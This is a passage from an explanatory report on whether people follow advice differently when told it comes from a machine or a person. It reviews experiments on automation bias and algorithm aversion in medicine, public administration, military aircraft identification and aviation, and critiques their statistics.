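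The hospital also has to match everything else about the advice, including its wording, its timing and any reasons given. Screenshots listed in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show that the invented AI in the mammography experiment displayed a heatmap over the image. If the software group gets a heatmap and the colleague group gets a sentence, the heatmap could explain any difference between the groups. The hospital would need to add similar markings to the colleague's advice or remove them from the aid's.

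Matching all this removes the features of real aids that cause delivery effects. Readers in the experiment have not worked beside a mostly silent aid for weeks. So if the label effect is zero, the hospital learns that the name makes no difference, but the aid could still be causing errors that a colleague would not cause.

The same experiment can test for algorithm aversion if the hospital includes plenty of scans on which the recommendation is right and the reader's first answer is wrong. Averse readers will accept the recommendation less often under the aid's name than under a colleague's. The hospital needs these scans anyway, since readers would soon stop trusting an adviser that was always wrong.

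### Measuring how far people move

For a recommendation such as "biopsy", the hospital can count how many readers change their answer. If the advice is a number, such as a percentage risk of cancer, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a reader first estimates the risk at 40%, sees advice of 60% and revises her estimate to 50%, she has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40% and 1 if she had moved to 60%.

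The formula has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, because it divides by zero. Researchers have to drop such a case, even though the agreement may have made the reader more confident. The result can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the reader reacts against the advice of 60% and moves from 40% to 30%, the weight is −0.5. If she moves up to 70%, it is 1.5. Small gaps between the first estimate and the advice produce the most extreme values. A reader who starts at 59%, sees 60% and ends at 62% gets a weight of 3 for a change of three points.

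Many researchers deal with this by clipping, which means replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. *Stuck on Suggestions* warns that clipping can pull the average towards the middle and hide the true size of the effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues allowed values up to 5 in either direction, because people sometimes end up more confident than their adviser.

Another formula divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. It always gives a value between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. If the first estimate is 40% and the advice is 60%, a person who moves up to 45% scores 0.25, and so does one who moves down to 30%. Researchers comparing the "machine" and "colleague" labels should choose a rule before they see the data, because one label may produce more extreme reactions than the other, and clipping would hide that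 difference.

A weight of 0.5 is often the best response to advice, though it may sound like a lot of deference. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) explain why by splitting an estimate into the truth, a random error and a constant bias. When people average several estimates, the random errors partly cancel out. Suppose the reader and her adviser are equally accurate, with independent random errors of variance V and no constant bias. If she gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of her final error is (1 − w)²V + w²V. This is smallest when w is 0.5, where it is half what it would be if she ignored the advice. If the adviser's typical error is half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8, and if it is twice the size, the best weight is 0.2.

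Bailey and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way toward the advice they receive, so they tend to give it too little weight. A weight close to 50% is therefore weak evidence of a bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the AI's figure influenced the pathologists' final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did, and treats this as confirmation of anchoring bias. But it also says that a weight of 50% is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent. To show anchoring, the experiment would have needed either the random number or a calculation of how much weight the AI deserved.

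Averages can also hide differences between people. If half of the readers adopt the advice completely and the other half ignore it, the average weight is 0.5, the same as if every reader had moved halfway towards the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore measured separately how often people used the advice at all, which they defined as moving the slider by at least 3.5% of its length, and how far those people moved it.

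### How many trials it takes

Suppose the hospital runs the experiment and looks only at trials in which the reader's first answer was right and the recommendation was wrong. It has 400 such trials in each advised group, and 400 on the same scans in the second-look group. These are invented results:

| Group | Changed from right to wrong | Share of 400 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Second look | 16 | 4% |
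| Colleague | 72 | 18% |
| Software | 84 | 21% |

The general advice effect is 18 − 4 = 14 percentage points, and the label effect is 21 − 18 = 3 points. An auditor who had only the second-look and software groups would have found a difference of 17 points and might have called all of it automation bias, although the same advice from a colleague would have produced 14 of those points.

The 3-point difference could be due to chance. The standard error of a difference between two shares is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n, which is 2.8 points here. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −2.5 to 8.5 points, which includes zero. The interval for the general advice effect is about 10 to 18 points, so that effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

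Because the interval for the label effect includes zero, a paper would report "no significant difference" between software and colleague, which readers might wrongly take to mean that the source made no difference. The data fit a label effect of 8 points about as well as one of −2. If the true effect were 3 points, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about four times out of five.

Sánchez makes the same point about a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, with an adjusted difference of 2 points (interval −4 to 8). According to Sánchez, this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and is "not evidence of equivalence".

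The hospital would need about 2,700 wrong-advice trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 3 points. To claim that the source makes no practical difference, it would have to decide in advance what size of effect would matter, say 5 points, and then show that the whole interval, usually a 90% interval for this test, lies between −5 and 5. With 400 trials per group, the interval runs from −1.6 to 7.6, so the hospital could claim neither a difference nor equivalence. If it found the same 3 points with 2,700 trials per group, the interval would run from 1.2 to 4.8, and the hospital could say that the label has an effect but that the effect is too small to matter.

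These figures are correct only if every trial is independent, which is rarely true. In the aneurysm experiment, all 360 readings came from nine people. Someone who defers to advice on one scan is likely to defer on the next, so 20 trials from one reader contain less information than single trials from 20 readers. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between trials by the same person. With 20 trials each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and the hospital would need about 7,900 trials per group, from nearly 400 readers.

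The experiment could use fewer readers if each one saw both labels, on different scans, because a reader who defers to everyone would defer under both. But readers who see the advice switch between "colleague" and "software" may guess the purpose of the experiment and try to look even-handed.

Only trials with wrong advice count towards these totals, and good aids rarely give wrong advice. If the aid were wrong on 5% of scans, 2,700 wrong-advice trials would require 54,000 readings, which is why experimenters plant so many errors. In the mammography experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, and Sánchez points out that this is far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong. The high error rate reduces the number of readings needed, but it also gives participants a reason to distrust the adviser that they would not have at work.

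### Why the result may differ at work

Some participants will overlook a label such as a small picture of a computer, and others will suspect that the researchers invented the colleague. If a fifth of the participants in each group disregard the label, a true effect of 3 points shrinks to 2.4, and the number of trials needed to detect it rises by more than half. Researchers can ask participants at the end who they thought had given the advice. They should still include the doubters in the main analysis, because people who doubt that a colleague wrote the advice may differ from people who doubt that software did, in which case removing both would make the two groups less comparable.

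Most of these experiments rely on deception. The "AI" advice in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues came from people, and Dratsch and colleagues had no working AI system. A hospital that deceives its own staff may lead them to distrust honest labels later. It can avoid this by using only scans on which a colleague and the aid independently made the same recommendation, including some on which both were wrong, so that the advice can truthfully be attributed to either. These scans may be harder than average, but both groups see the same ones, so the comparison remains fair.

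Low stakes are also a problem. Participants in the mammography experiment were not deciding about real patients, so they may have looked less carefully at the cases and relied more on whatever advice they got, which would inflate the general advice effect. The label effect could become larger or smaller, because careless participants may use the name to judge quickly whether the advice is good, or may not read it.

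Many participants are also amateurs at the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to work out why some experiments on AI systems that explain their output find automation bias and others do not. Several of the studies that found it had hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had neither knowledge nor a stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Others had given experts a task from outside their jobs. For instance, medical students labelled articles by topic. Three studies in which experts did something like their real work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and four more found none. (The survey's totals don't quite add up, since it counts nine studies with evidence of the bias and then sorts ten.)

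Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the automation bias in earlier studies arose because participants had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations. That is plausible, but experts also have less reason to defer because they know more. Most of the studies that found the bias also asked for predictions about the future, which are harder. The mammography experiment fits their pattern poorly too. Its very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, were doing a familiar task and still got most of the wrongly labelled images wrong.

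The survey does not compare machines with human advisers, so it does not show whether the label changes how people respond to advice. A worker hurrying through a task for a small payment would probably accept a colleague's answer as readily as a machine's. The survey suggests that experiments with amateurs exaggerate how far professionals follow advice from any source. To learn whether professionals treat machines differently, researchers have to run the source comparison with professionals, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did when they asked dermatologists whether to biopsy a skin lesion.

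Finally, Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, a dissertation on how advisers react when people ignore them, points out that the human adviser in many studies is only a series of computer-generated numbers or old answers from earlier participants, so nobody can take offence if the participant ignores the advice. At work, a reader may give a colleague's advice some weight just because he might be less willing to help next time if she keeps overruling him. An experiment without a real colleague leaves out this pressure, so it will tend to understate how often people follow a real colleague's wrong advice and make software look worse by comparison. The hospital could restore some of the pressure by naming a colleague whom the reader knows and telling her that he will see her final answer.

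## What changes when people believe the adviser is a machine

Comparisons between machine and human advisers have given opposite results. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and called this algorithm appreciation. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1998 study on the persuasiveness of expert systems as evidence of appreciation, and a 2006 study on whether patients trust computers as evidence of aversion.

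The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and his co-authors described people who had seen an algorithm fail, and someone who hasn't may well expect a computer to do better than a person. Neither preference is a mistake in itself. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes algorithm appreciation as a tendency to over-trust algorithms, but preferring an algorithm is over-trust only if the algorithm is no better than the person.

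### Paintings, photographs and sarcasm

Vodrahalli and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment, the one in which a small picture of a person or a computer appeared beside identical advice. The table gives the share of answers that participants changed after seeing the advice, and which source they thought would do better at the task:

| Task | Changed, "person" label | Changed, "computer" label | Thought to be better |
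|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| City in a photograph | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Income from census facts | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |
| Sarcasm in a forum post | 39.8% | 34.0% | People |

The label effect was about 6 percentage points on every task, but in the opposite direction on sarcasm. In a statistical model of all four tasks, people were more likely to use advice from the source they thought was better, and the label had no clear effect beyond that. People who used the advice moved about as far towards it under either label.

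The participants therefore treated the label as information about competence. Someone who thinks computers are bad at detecting sarcasm will discount a computer's opinion on it, as she would discount the opinion of a colleague who often misses it. The label was misleading here, because the advice and its stated accuracy were the same under both labels. But people may reasonably doubt an accuracy figure that a researcher gives them.

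The computer label also increased the benefit of advice on some tasks. On paintings, advice raised accuracy by 11.8 points under the computer label and 7.1 under the person label. On photographs, the gains were 6.2 and 3.7 points. The advice was usually better than the participants' own answers, so using it more often tended to help them. On sarcasm, where they used the computer's advice less, both groups gained 3.3 points. A label effect is harmful only if it moves people away from the level of reliance that the advice's accuracy justifies.

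The evidence that beliefs explain the label effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the painting and sarcasm tasks with about 200 people in Britain and 200 in Asia. Beliefs about which source was better predicted the use of advice in Britain about as well as in the United States, but the link in Asia was weaker and could have been due to chance. In another version of the painting task, the researchers told some participants that the advice was 65% accurate and others that it was 95% accurate. Beliefs made almost no difference in the first group, and in the second the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

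### What doctors say about the source and what they do

Professionals may rely less on the label because they can judge the advice itself. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy a skin lesion shown in a single image, then gave them a real AI model's output, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. The dermatologists changed 29.7% of their answers when the advice was labelled as AI and 29.8% when it was labelled as human. Accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% in both groups. But a sample this small could easily miss a difference of several percentage points, and the supposed human adviser was a stranger, whereas dermatologists would normally consult colleagues they know.

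In a larger comparison, Gaube and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight cases with an X-ray, a short history and a proposed diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing as well as experts in the field. In fact, human experts had prepared all the advice.

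The doctors rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed with the advice, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as coming from the AI. The other doctors rated it about 0.2 points lower, which could have been chance. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion in their ratings. But the two groups' reductions differ by only about 0.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.2, so that difference could also be chance.

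The label made no detectable difference to the diagnoses. Whoever had supposedly given the advice, radiologists did about 40% better when it was right than when it was wrong, and the other doctors did about 38% better. Wrong advice was accepted both times by 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors. Some of them might have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone, but the study had no group without advice for comparison.

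The researchers scored a doctor as correct if she disagreed with a wrong diagnosis, even if her own diagnosis was also wrong. Their measure of accuracy therefore measures agreement with the advice, so it is a poor guide to how patients would have fared but a good one to whether the label changes reliance. However, the results are too imprecise to rule out a label effect. In both groups of doctors, they are compatible with one label having roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

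Gaube and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why radiologists rated the AI's advice lower but followed it anyway. The difference in ratings may have been too small to matter, the ratings may not have reflected the doctors' real attitudes, or the doctors may have said what they thought was expected of them. Whichever is true, a hospital should not use a staff survey to judge how much its doctors rely on the aid. Its radiologists might say they distrust the aid while following its advice as readily as a colleague's. If the hospital then persuaded them to trust it more, they could make more commission errors.

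### A teacher's contract

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied public administration, where people often have to weigh a score against other evidence. Their Dutch participants played members of a school board, which in the Netherlands can include parents and other volunteers. They had to end the contract of one of three new teachers. They saw a short written assessment of each teacher by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which to believe. All participants heard that the score was 95% accurate, but some heard that it came from a machine-learning algorithm and the rest that it came from consultants.

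In the first study, with 605 people, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when an algorithm had supposedly produced it, and 11.9% when consultants had. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Across both studies they were 11.1% and 10.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to 3.7 percentage points. If 5 points is the smallest difference that would matter, these studies come close to providing evidence that the label made no practical difference, which most null results cannot provide.

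Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by asking whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert. They conclude that they found none, but this test can detect only a label effect. Participants could still have relied on the score too much or too little. If they believed it was 95% accurate, the nearly nine in ten who overrode it probably gave it too little weight, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

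Scores may also have little influence on people's decisions in this kind of task. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that earlier reports of automation bias came from aviation and healthcare, where people routinely use reliable automation and have learned to trust it. Their own participants encountered the algorithm once, in a survey.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second study also tested for *selective adherence*, a form of confirmation bias in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person it concerns. For some participants, the researchers changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname from a typical Dutch one to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one.

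The evidence for this is weak. The p-value was 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. It drops to 0.042 in a one-sided test, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc justify on the grounds that they registered their prediction in advance. When they excluded people who had not read the task properly, the difference shrank (9.5% against 7%) and was not significant in either test. They argue that surveys tend to understate discrimination because participants know how they ought to answer. That is a reason to expect a larger effect outside the survey, but it doesn't make the measured effect more certain.

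They had also predicted that an algorithm would make selective adherence worse, because a score that looks neutral gives people permission to act on a prejudice. The results lean the other way:

| Source of the score | Dismissed, Dutch surname | Dismissed, Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |

The surname made a difference of 1 point when the score came from an algorithm and nearly 7 points when it came from consultants. This contrast could be due to chance (p = 0.147), so it does not show that an algorithm protects against prejudice. But an auditor who finds that officials follow a risk score more often for one ethnic group should not assume that the software is the cause, because the officials might have treated a consultant's report the same way.

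### Civil servants after a scandal

For their third study, in February 2021, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the task to 1,345 Dutch civil servants. This time the label mattered. Only 4.8% followed the algorithm's score, while 8.6% followed the consultants', and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 6.5 percentage points. The effect of the surname also reversed. They dismissed the low-scoring teacher in 5.0% of cases when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one.

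A month earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to select benefit claims for closer checks, with nationality as one of its criteria. Officials examined the selected claims by hand and wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A third of the civil servants in the study mentioned this case when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

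Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal caused both reversals by making civil servants wary of algorithms and alert to discrimination. As support, they report that the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm's score 6.9% of the time and the consultants' score 8.8% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But with a group of that size, the study could easily miss a real difference of 3 or 4 points.

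The scandal is still the most plausible explanation. It fits with what Dietvorst and his co-authors found, that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, although most of these civil servants had presumably only read about the errors. But the third study also differed from the first two in other ways. Its participants were older, and nearly three-quarters were men. They belonged to a survey panel with links to the government, so they may have been especially keen to appear fair. They all saw the version of the task in which the teacher with the lowest score had the best written assessment, although this version had made little difference before. Since no civil servants took part before the scandal, the studies can't separate its effect from the effect of being a civil servant.

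### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The experiment with cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, compared AI with human advice, though it is better known for comparing soldiers with civilians. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, 236 cadets took part. The researchers took the 702 civilians from an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2024) of 9,000 adults in nine countries, choosing people aged 25 or under who had been to university.

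Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After answering, they saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing, and decided at random whether the recommendation would be right.

Civilians switched their answer 12.1% of the time after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice. For cadets, the rates were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the full survey of 9,000 adults, people switched most often after advice from a well-tested source. The differences between types of adviser were statistically significant in that survey, but even small differences can be significant in a sample that large.

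The cadets responded much more to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, a gap about ten times as large as the one between AI and human advice. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%).

These rates do not match the paper's own descriptive tables, which show that civilians switched in 23% of the trials with advice and cadets in 14%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The researchers may have divided the number of switches for each kind of adviser by all the trials with advice, instead of only the trials with that kind of adviser. The two civilian rates would then add up to the overall rate, and they do (12.1 + 11.1 = 23.2). The cadets' rates add up to 12.6%, which is close to 14% but not close enough to confirm this explanation.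 If it is correct, all the rates should be about twice as high, and the label effect would still be small, at about 2 percentage points among civilians and 1 among cadets.

The paper's headline result is that civilians showed "automation bias" in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. These figures count switches to wrong advice in the easier rounds, among trials with AI advice. The paper gives no matching figure for wrong advice from the human analyst, so the result does not show that the machine caused the errors. People who switch less after any advice will also switch less after wrong AI advice. The percentages also understate how often people followed wrong advice when they got it, because the denominator includes trials in which the advice was right. A statistical model of the wrong-advice trials alone estimated rates of 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets.

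A more serious problem is that the matching figures for algorithm aversion, 45.1% and 44.4%, seem to cover every easy trial with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the participant. They are supposed to show how often people rejected correct AI advice that contradicted their first answer. But 702 civilians did five easy rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 on which the paper's percentages are based. If the figures do include all these trials, a participant who correctly identified an aircraft, heard the AI confirm it and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms. The finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias may largely result from this way of counting.

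The cadets also had a better reason to keep their own answers. In practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the civilians and 50% for guessing. Someone who is close to guessing should usually follow an adviser who has "undergone extensive testing". After adjusting for practice scores, the researchers still found that cadets followed wrong AI advice less often. They attribute this to military education and exposure to AI, but the experiment cannot separate these from other differences between American cadets in 2025 and young civilians in nine countries in 2022.

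### Real and artificial faces

Pearson, Dror and colleagues, in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), ran a source comparison that can be used to estimate both the label effect and the general advice effect. They asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or an artificial image. The participants received guidance presented as coming from either AI or other people. The researchers had made up all of it, and half was wrong.

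On average, participants' answers matched the guidance for 48.4 faces when it came from AI and 46.9 when it came from people. The difference could be due to chance, and accuracy did not differ significantly either.

Someone who ignored the guidance would still have agreed with it on 40 of the 80 faces, whatever her accuracy, because half of the guidance was right. If she judged 70% of the faces correctly, for example, she would agree with the right guidance on 28 of 40 faces and with the wrong guidance on the 12 of 40 that she misjudged. Participants agreed with guidance from people on about 7 more faces than that, and with guidance from AI on about 8.5 more. As shares of the 80 faces, the general advice effect was about 9 percentage points and the label effect about 2.

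The same arithmetic also casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that people used the guidance strategically. They based this on the finding that participants agreed with right guidance on about 13 more faces than with wrong guidance. But the person who ignored the guidance would have had a gap of 16 faces, simply because she was usually right. A gap of 13 is therefore no evidence that anyone could tell good guidance from bad.

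Pearson and colleagues put more weight on a link between attitudes and performance. Among participants with AI guidance, those who felt more positive about AI were worse at telling real faces from artificial ones. Among participants with human guidance, trust in people showed no such link. The researchers infer that AI guidance may be especially likely to bias people. This inference goes beyond the evidence, because the link is only a correlation, participants filled in the questionnaires after the task, and the two groups did about equally well overall.

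The result raises the possibility that opposite label effects cancel out in the averages of this and other experiments, with enthusiasts relying on advice more when they think it comes from AI and sceptics relying on it less. A hospital whose readers showed no label effect on average might still have some who follow the aid too much because it is a machine and others who ignore it for the same reason. To find out, the hospital would have to ask readers what they think of machines before the experiment, then compare the label effect between enthusiasts and sceptics.

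### Missing and false labels

An experiment that only compares an AI label with a human label can show that people treat the two sources differently, but not which label is responsible. Finding that out requires a group that sees no label. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *Label Over Logic?*, in which they asked 505 Americans to judge the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that a practice must be good because it is traditional. One group was told nothing about the source. The other groups were told that the comments came from a person, an AI, a person with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. In fact, all the comments came from people with AI assistance.

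Participants rated how logical each comment was on a five-point scale. They gave sound comments similar ratings under every label. These are their average ratings for comments with a fallacy:

| Label | Average rating (5 = most logical) |
|---|---|
| Person | 3.35 |
| Person with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

People judged comments labelled "AI" much as they judged comments with no label, and they were less critical when they believed a person had done the writing. They also spent about three minutes less on the whole task when the label named a person or a person with AI assistance. Their mistake was to trust human writers too much, though without the last row the results would look like prejudice against AI.

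The 0.8-point difference is surprisingly large for a change of label and needs replication. Judging an argument also differs from taking advice, because the participants had no decision to make and no first answer to defend.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, found something similar with advice about money. They showed each of 285 Americans four of eight financial dilemmas, about matters such as credit-card debt and emergency savings. For each dilemma, they wrote the same recommendation in three styles: neutral and analytical like an AI assistant, measured like a financial planner, and chatty like an online forum. One group saw correct labels on the advice, another saw false labels, and a third saw none.

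Compared with no label, a human expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable, by 0.23 standard deviations, and made the advice seem clearer and better suited to the situation, by 0.19. An AI label made no significant difference to any ratings of the advice, its risks or the source's knowledge.

The style of the advice had broader effects. People found the planner's version clearer and more fitting than the AI's version by 0.33 standard deviations and worried less about its safety. An expert label improved ratings by about the same amount whether or not the style matched it. A firm could exploit this by putting a planner's name on a chatbot's output, or only giving it a planner's tone.

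Kapadia and colleagues had ChatGPT write the AI versions and then wrote the other two themselves, so the two they wrote may simply have been better. They also asked only for ratings, including whether people would feel comfortable following the advice. People can rate advice differently without acting on it differently, as Gaube and colleagues found with radiologists.

### Attitudes in general and beliefs about a task

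The cadets and civilians in the aircraft experiment show the same gap between what people say about AI and how they use its advice. Asked whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, civilians agreed by a margin of 27 percentage points, while cadets disagreed by a margin of 7. Yet neither group treated AI advice significantly differently from human advice. Neither people's overall attitude to AI nor their knowledge of it predicted whether they followed its wrong advice.

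People's answers about AI are more useful when the question is about the task at hand. In the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, participants said whether an AI or an average person would be better at the task, and their answers predicted whether they used the advice. A hospital that wants to know how its readers will respond to the aid should therefore ask whether they think the aid or a colleague is better at judging a shadow on a scan. Their opinion of AI in general is probably a weaker predictor.

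### How large the label effect is

In experiments that recorded how people used the advice, labelling the adviser as a machine rather than a person usually changed how often they followed it by 0 to 6 percentage points. People followed machines more on tasks they thought suited machines, such as dating paintings. They followed machines less on tasks involving sarcasm, where they thought people were better, and after a public scandal about an algorithm. The experiments with doctors found no difference in behaviour but were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

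Whether people favour or discount advice labelled as a machine's seems to depend mainly on how competent they expect the source to be. That expectation can come from the kind of task, what they have heard about the adviser's accuracy or testing, or errors they have seen or read about. Expertise may weaken the label's effect by giving people other grounds for judging the advice. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier work in which algorithm appreciation faded among experts, and they found no algorithm appreciation in either group of doctors they studied.

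These results are evidence against the simplest version of the overtrust account, in which people defer to machines because they are machines. If people did, they should have followed the computer on sarcasm too, and followed the algorithm more than the consultants when deciding on a teacher's contract. The results fit better with the view that people treat a machine's advice much as they treat anyone else's, giving advice more weight when they expect its source to be good at the task.

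These results also fit the cognitive-heuristic account, since a colleague's advice saves as much effort as a machine's. But they do not confirm it, because people who were unsure of their own answers would also have followed both equally.

Overtrust could still develop from long experience, which these experiments did not provide. Gaube and colleagues gave each doctor eight cases, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked each participant for a single decision.

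## Errors that come from how machines give advice

A source comparison changes only who the advice is said to come from, so it cannot detect the effects of how the advice is delivered. Whoever is named as the source, the hospital's aid alerts the reader only when it detects a suspicious shadow, is as accurate at four in the morning as at noon, and misreads the same harmless pattern every time.

Researchers would have to replace the aid with a person who behaved exactly as it does to learn whether an error caused by how advice is given requires a machine. If those receiving the advice still made the error, the cause would be a way of giving advice that is typical of machines but that a person could also adopt. Few researchers have tried this, so for most of these errors the best available evidence comes from situations in which a person gives advice in a similar way.

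### Silence read as an all-clear

When an aid gives no alert, the person reading the scan learns that a tumour is less likely. Suppose 10% of patients have a tumour and the aid is right on 85% of scans, for sick and healthy patients alike. Among scans without an alert, the share with a tumour is (0.1 × 0.15) / (0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.85), or about 2%. If a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a needless biopsy, the reader is right not to order a biopsy at 2%. But the aid gives no alert for 15 of every 100 tumours, and looking at last year's scan is far less burdensome than a biopsy. The reader can therefore be right to skip a biopsy because there was no alert, but wrong to skip checking the earlier scan for the same reason.

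The best-known evidence that people stop checking for themselves is the flight experiment in Skitka's report to NASA. Students with an automated monitor missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to be the journal publication of the same experiment.

The task tempted students to wait for the monitor's announcements. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. Tracking the moving target with a joystick needed constant attention, while the gauges and the map needed only an occasional look. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press a button before the gauge returned to normal. Students with the monitor could watch the target until the monitor announced something. Yet they tracked the target no better than students without it, and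 they found the work just as difficult.

The abstract of the published paper describes the unaided students as having outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid. That is true of the events on which the monitor failed, but not of the total. The averages in Skitka's report allow a breakdown:

| Correct responses | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the monitor worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
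| 12 events on which it failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The monitor raised the students' success rate by 13 percentage points on events where it worked and lowered it by 52 points where it failed. If students had kept behaving the same way, the monitor would have had to fail on more than about a fifth of events to do more harm than good. Even this estimate favours the unaided students, because six of the 12 failures were wrong directives, which the unaided students never received.

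The students may have missed so much because they left the gauges and the map to the monitor. Those who reported feeling that it let them off-load responsibility for these tasks missed more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more of its wrong directives (0.66). People also off-load responsibility onto each other, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, cited by Skitka, people watching a screen for brief flashes of light made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A reader who shares the day's list with two colleagues may likewise look less carefully at each scan.

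In Skitka's next experiment, pairs of students did not do significantly better than students who flew alone. She compared 48 pairs with 48 students flying alone, all of whom had the monitor. In each pair, a co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and the map while also doing multiplication problems. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. The multiplication may have taken up most of the co-pilots' attention, and the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit from adding a second person.

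Neither experiment replaced the monitor with a person, such as a second student who read out events over a headset and omitted the same six. Research on social loafing suggests that students would also miss some of those events with a human partner, but it doesn't show whether they would miss as many.

Omission errors, in which a reader misses an abnormality because the aid gave no alert, depend on the machine mainly because hospitals seldom pay a person to sit beside a reader and speak only when something looks wrong. A colleague who has checked a scan normally says so, even if he found nothing. When the aid gives no alert, the reader cannot tell whether the software found nothing suspicious or never processed the scan.

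### A prompt in place of a check

The most quoted evidence for commission errors is an early cockpit simulation by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe it, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. They report that 75% of pilots complied, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages but describes the pilots only as shutting down "an engine". Skitka's later account supports Jovchevski and colleagues' version, because she describes a choice between two engines in which the computer indicated a problem with one and the remaining instruments indicated a problem with the other.

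These percentages probably come from very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991), published the previous year, described a simulation with twelve crews from one major airline. The simulation compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones. One electronic checklist required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, and the other detected completed items and marked them off automatically.

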